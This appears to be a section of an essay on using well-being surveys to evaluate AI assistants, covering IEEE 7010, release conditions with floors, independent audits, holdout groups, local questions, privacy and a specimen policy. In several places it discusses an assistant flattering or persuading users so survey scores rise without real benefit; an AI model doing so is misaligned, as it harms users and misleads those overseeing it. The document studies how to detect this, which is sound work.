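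This argument works if the survey measures the three goods correctly. If an assistant can raise users' answers more easily by talking than by helping, some of the gain from 10 to 17.3 will exist only in the survey. A developer can also train a model on written principles, instead of on survey scores or engagement, and use the survey only to check the results. If such a model left people worse off, an ordinary survey would have a fair chance of showing it. If the developer had trained the model on the survey, it would need other evidence, such as tests of users' skills or reports from their friends, to tell whether a rising score reflected real benefit.

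## Which ways of using the instruments limit these failures?

A remedy for an assistant that flatters users may not help with a test result due to chance or a benefit the survey doesn't measure. Developers can combine several designs, but each adds cost, and some make scores harder to compare.

### A procedure: IEEE 7010

In 2020, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that also writes technical standards, published a procedure for assessing how an AI product affects people's well-being. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020) explain the procedure in *IEEE 7010*, but they helped write it, so their account is favorable. IEEE classes it as a recommended practice, which is firmer than a guide but weaker than a full standard, and companies don't have to follow it.

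The core of the procedure is a *well-being impact assessment* with five activities:

1. The company describes the product, the need it meets, its intended and unintended users, everyone else it might affect, and the likely benefits and harms. It then asks users and the other people affected about these, for example in interviews or focus groups.
2. It puts together a dashboard of well-being indicators. For each one, it records the source, the domain, the reason for choosing it and any changes it has made.
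3. It collects data before people use the product and at intervals afterwards, both from the people affected and from similar people for comparison.
4. It analyses the data and uses the results to improve the product.
5. It repeats the cycle, improving the assessment as well as the product.

The indicators cover 12 domains: affect (roughly, mood), community, culture, education, economy, environment, human settlements, health, government, psychological well-being, satisfaction with life, and work. Companies should take indicators from established well-being research where they can, but they may adapt one that doesn't fit, such as one that describes a whole country when the product has only a few thousand users.

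The interviews are probably the most useful part of the procedure. It counts anyone the product might affect as a stakeholder, including the husband in the failing marriage, so the company would have to ask people like him what it is like to receive messages that an assistant helped to write. For a product used in schools, Schiff and colleagues would expect the company to talk to students, teachers, parents and administrators. Interviews are an inexpensive way to find out about goods that a standard questionnaire omits.

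The procedure is weaker on what to do with the results. Schiff and colleagues describe no score at which a product fails, and they leave most decisions about how to respond to the company. Comparing users with similar people also gives weaker evidence of cause than random assignment. Schiff and colleagues accept that attributing changes to a product is difficult, but they see this as a reason to improve the assessments rather than abandon them.

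A company also takes a risk if it keeps adjusting its product until well-being scores improve. It is then optimizing for those scores, even though engineers make the changes instead of a training algorithm.

When Schiff and colleagues wrote, nobody had published a case study of the procedure in use, so they used hypothetical examples such as self-driving cars. The official record, IEEE (2020), lists the standard as active but shows no current projects from the group that wrote it. A successor, IEEE's *Global AI Systems Flourishing Initiative*, plans to continue the work with guides, recommended indicators and pilot projects, but it presents no results yet, so the case for the procedure still rests on its steps being sensible.

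### Five conditions for expanding a system

Ruan and colleagues offer the decision rule that IEEE 7010 lacks. They would normally let an organisation approve or expand an AI system only if it meets five conditions:

1. Overall flourishing is higher than it would have been without the system.
2. No important dimension of flourishing falls below a threshold agreed in advance.
3. No group that the system substantially affects suffers an unacceptable loss.
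4. The result holds up under other reasonable weights, measures, time periods and assumptions about cause.
5. The system does at least as well as any feasible alternative.

The second and third conditions are *non-compensatory*, which means that a gain elsewhere can't make up for failing them. To see the difference this makes, suppose a company randomly assigns users to the current version of its assistant or a new one, and surveys them six months later. The scores are invented:

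| | Current version | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 6.5 | 7.2 | +0.7 |
| Health | 7.0 | 7.1 | +0.1 |
| Meaning | 6.5 | 7.0 | +0.5 |
| Character | 7.0 | 7.3 | +0.3 |
| Relationships | 6.0 | 5.2 | −0.8 |
| Financial security | 6.0 | 6.2 | +0.2 |
| **Arithmetic mean** | 6.50 | 6.67 | +0.17 |
| **Geometric mean** | 6.49 | 6.62 | +0.13 |

A company that looked only at the ordinary average would release the new version. The geometric mean, which Gloo's benchmark uses to penalise weak areas, is also higher for the new version, because a relationship score of 5.2 is not low enough to pull it down much. That score could fall to 4.6 before the new version's geometric mean dropped below the current version's, and to 4.2 before its ordinary average did.

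If the company had agreed beforehand on a floor, a rule that no domain may drop by more than 0.3 points, the new version would fail no matter how happy its users were.

The new version may also fail the fourth condition. With equal weights, relationships count for about 17% of the average. The new version would score lower than the current one if relationships counted for more than 31% and the other five domains shared the rest equally. Someone who thinks relationships are a third of a good life would therefore reject the new version based on the average alone.

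Ruan and colleagues state their second condition as a minimum level for each dimension, but for a chatbot it makes more sense to limit how far any dimension may drop. The users of an app for lonely people might average 4 on relationships before they open it. With a fixed minimum of 5, the app would then fail even if it helped them.

The company also has to decide how to treat an inconclusive trial. If a version fails only when there is proof of harm, the company can pass a harmful version by running a trial too small to detect the harm. A stricter rule requires the whole 95% interval for each domain to lie above −0.3, which gives the company a reason to run a large trial. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 2 and the new version changes nothing. With 100 people in each group, the margin of error is about 0.55 points, so the version would usually fail. With 700 in each group, it has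 an 80% chance of passing in any one domain, but only about a 26% chance of passing in all six if the errors are independent. With 2,000, its chance of passing in all six is about 98%.

Ruan and colleagues apply their conditions to a hypothetical company that introduces AI into about 2,000 jobs. Output rises 15% and errors fall 12%, but workers lose autonomy, financial security and meaning in their work. The company would have to redesign the system, for example by guaranteeing retraining or giving workers a say in how they use it, and then test it again. Floors protect only the goods that the company measures, so a rule like this might have helped the housing officer who can no longer write a letter unaided, but only if somebody had measured his writing.

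They can also miss serious harm to a small minority, because it barely changes an average. The third condition helps if the people harmed belong to a group that someone thought to check, such as people who live alone. The company can also compare how many people in each trial group dropped by 3 points or more. Noise and bad luck will cause some large drops in both groups, but more of them among users of the new version would be a warning.

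A floor can also block a good change. If a new version helped more people leave abusive partners, relationship scores might well be lower six months later. When a version fails to meet a floor, the company should stop and find out why, rather than treat the failure as proof of harm. If the people affected help set the thresholds, as Ruan and colleagues want, the company will probably find it harder to explain away every failure.

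### Keeping the audit separate

An assistant could meet every minimum score by persuading users to give higher answers. The simplest protection is to keep both the survey and any model that predicts its answers out of training.

The release decision still selects for high scores, so the company also needs an audit that uses measures nobody relied on during development. A second questionnaire is not enough. If the 12 items guided development, the WHOQOL-BREF would not be an independent check, because it also asks people how satisfied they are with their personal relationships. An assistant that has convinced a woman that nobody gets everything they want from other people will probably have raised her scores on both questionnaires.

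A good audit measure, such as a test of skill, goes wrong for different reasons than the survey does. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) suggests judging an assistant partly by whether it helps users build the skills to do a task alone later. The housing officer can't pass a writing test just because an assistant has told him that he writes well.

Researchers can also ask the user's friends, who may notice that the user has stopped calling. Flattering the user doesn't change a friend's answer. But friends see only part of a person's life and sometimes hold grudges. Records of behaviour, such as hours spent with other people, are also hard for an AI to improve just by talking to the user, though fewer hours with friends could mean either that the user is neglecting them or that the user is caring for a new baby.

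To detect slow harm, the company can keep a *holdout group*, a random sample of users who stay on an old version while everyone else gets the updates. Suppose each of ten updates lowers the average relationship score by 0.03 points. If scores have a standard deviation of 2, the company would need about 70,000 people in each group to detect the effect of one update. If it instead compared the latest version with the one from before all ten updates, the drop would be 0.3 points, and it could detect that with about 700 people in each group.

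People in the holdout group would still need urgent safety fixes, so their version would change somewhat. The comparison also can't show whether any version is better than none. To test that, Ruan and colleagues call for trials in which one group goes without AI. Their workplace pilot instead uses a staggered rollout, in which departments that get the system later serve as the comparison for those that get it first. Workers may accept this more easily, since every department eventually gets the system. But once the last department has joined, no comparison group remains, so the pilot would miss harm that takes years to develop.

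Even a separate audit can become a target if the company keeps using it. Suppose each harmful version has a 10% chance of passing by luck, and engineers change something and resubmit after each failure. The chance that a harmful version passes within ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Changing the product until it passes has much the same effect as training the model on the audit.

The engineers also learn from each failure. If the auditor reports that users are seeing less of their friends, the engineers may add reminders to meet people. Users might then spend more time with people without having better friendships, and the measure would no longer be an independent check.

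Repeating the audit with new users makes a harmful version less likely to pass by chance. If it passes one audit 10% of the time, it would pass two only 1% of the time. But a version that reliably scores well on the measure despite being harmful will pass again, so the second audit needs a different measure. An outside auditor could keep a set of measures that the company has not seen, choose from it at random, and limit how many times the company can try. After using a measure, the auditor could publish it, so that outsiders can criticise it and engineers can use it in development.

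The drawback of secrecy is that engineers who learn only that their product failed don't know what to fix. If the auditor found that users were in danger, it would have to tell the company at once, even if that meant a good measure could no longer be used as a secret test.

### Local questions and users' own goals

An audit doesn't help if the company has chosen the wrong goods. One remedy is to let the people concerned write the questions. During the COVID-19 pandemic, students and staff at Delft University of Technology helped to design a survey of their own well-being, called My Wellness Check. *Designing Positive AI* (van der Maden, 2024) reports that 20,311 people took part in seven studies over two years. One study, with 1,719 people, compared the local survey with a validated general questionnaire and with a questionnaire for a specific domain. The local survey had more favourable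 results, but the comparison was part of the project that produced the survey.

My Wellness Check informed a university's decisions, not the design of a chatbot. Van der Maden drew on it for a method that AI designers could follow. The designers find out what well-being means to people in a particular setting, turn that into measures, design a product to improve well-being, test it and start again. Students tried the method on dating, nutrition and music streaming, and experts judged the results. The method has not been used in industry, which Van der Maden lists as a limitation.

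Local questions make scores harder to compare across surveys. A score of 7 on Delft's survey can't be compared with a 7 from another university that uses its own questions. A company can avoid most of this problem by scoring local questions separately from the 12 items, as the WHOQOL Group did with its national questions.

Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, would give users and communities much more control. They want AI systems to support "user-authored" flourishing, in which each user decides which goals the assistant should help with. A user could choose an assistant that just follows instructions or one that helps them live up to their ideals. Communities could write their own norms and add them to a general model. For example, parents might buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity. Independent auditors would check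 that a model followed its stated norms.

This is a good answer to the problem of weights. The devout woman who believes that divorce would break a promise to God could tell the assistant, which could take her belief into account before she decided anything. But Laukkonen and colleagues go too far when they claim that any centralized attempt to define the good life "inevitably collapses into paternalism or authoritarianism". Health services recommend exercise and friendship to whole countries without becoming authoritarian. Choice can also achieve less than they hope, because developers can so far steer a model towards a chosen set of values only to a limited extent, as they note, and because the person choosing may not be the user. In the homeschooling example, the parents choose the values for an assistant that their child uses.

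Users' goals can also shift under the assistant's influence. The man who wanted to repair his relationship with his daughter might come to focus on his stamps instead and report excellent progress. The company could record his goals in his own words at the start, then later ask about both those and his current ones. If he has dropped the original goal, he can say whether he is glad he did.

Personal goals make it nearly impossible to compare one user with another. A man who wants to learn ten words of Italian and a woman who wants to stop drinking may both report progress of 8 out of 10. A company could still compare two versions of its assistant. If users set their goals before the company randomly assigns them to a version, easy and hard goals will be about equally common in both groups.

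### Paternalism, privacy and consent

Asking users how they are doing doesn't push them towards anything, so the charge of paternalism applies mainly when a developer uses the survey to shape the assistant's behaviour and thereby promotes its own idea of a good life. Anderson and colleagues reply that users of their well-being mode would choose it knowing what it aims at, and could overrule the assistant or leave the mode.

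This answers the simplest form of the objection, since nobody has to accept a coach. But Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults, labels and screen design can still steer people. Declining something labelled "well-being mode" sounds like turning down one's own well-being. They want companies to audit these design choices, which is fairly easy. A company could, for example, randomly vary which mode is on by default. If 80% of people used the coach when it was the default and 20% when it was not, most of the 80% were probably not really choosing it.

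However, no default is neutral. A mode trained on approval also steers people, usually towards what they already think, so the fact that defaults influence people is not in itself a reason to keep the current one.

The right to overrule the assistant works best for people who know what they want and less well for those whose judgement the assistant has already affected. If an assistant has encouraged a man's suspicions for months, for example, he may reject every suggestion that he see a doctor. But letting the assistant insist would give the company a power few people would want it to have. Laukkonen and colleagues leave open when, if ever, an assistant should resist a user's stated wishes for the sake of the user's long-term flourishing.

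Privacy is harder to protect. The WHOQOL-BREF includes questions about sex, money and low moods, and the answers would be stored on a company's servers with the user's conversations. Anderson and colleagues want companies to collect as little as possible, and only from people who opt in. They add that companies already optimize for engagement and retention without any audit of the long-term effects, which is true but doesn't make it safe to collect more sensitive data.

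The proposed well-being mode is meant to detect when a user keeps seeking reassurance, loses sleep or starts to depend on the assistant for ordinary decisions. To do this, the system has to keep some record of weeks of intimate conversations. Users could have the right to see and delete this record, but the assistant would be less likely to detect these patterns if they deleted it.

In workplaces, Ruan and colleagues would show employers only combined results. This protects people in large departments better than those in small teams. If four people average 7.0 and the average drops to 6.2 when a fifth joins, anyone who assumes the other four scores haven't changed can work out that the newcomer scored 3.

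Even if the woman with the failing marriage agrees to answer questions about herself, she can't consent on her husband's behalf to what she tells the assistant about him. Agreeing to a survey also doesn't mean agreeing to let a company train on the answers, and one person's influence is hard to remove from a trained model, so a company should ask for each permission separately. It can then randomly assign versions among the people who agreed, which keeps the comparison fair, but the results may not hold for people who said no.

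### A specimen policy

A company that makes a general assistant for adults might publish a policy like the following. The numbers are illustrative, and the company would have to justify those in a real policy.

| Part | What the company commits to |
|---|---|
| Instrument | The 12-item Secure Flourish measure, with the wording unchanged and all six domains reported separately. Users in each country help write extra local questions, which the company scores separately. |
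| Use | Comparing versions of the assistant. The company does not train on the answers or on predictions of them, and does not tie staff bonuses to them. |
| Population | Adults who have agreed to take part, in countries where the company has tested the questions. Participants can withdraw and delete their answers. The results do not cover children or people who declined. |
| Known gaps | Skill, knowledge, autonomy and effects on people who don't use the assistant. Each year, a random sample of participants writes a letter and checks some claims without help. |
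| Floors | Six months after the start of a trial, the whole 95% interval for each domain must lie above −0.3 points relative to the comparison group. The same floors apply separately to people under 25, people who live alone and people who already used the assistant daily. Each comparison needs at least 2,000 people on each side. A panel that includes users sets the floors before the trial. If a version fails, the company pauses its release and publishes the reason. |
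| Audit | An outside auditor uses measures that the company has not seen, allows two attempts a year and publishes each measure after use. A random 2% of participants keep the previous year's version, with safety fixes. |
| Revision date | 1 October 2027, or sooner if the auditor finds serious harm that the survey missed. |
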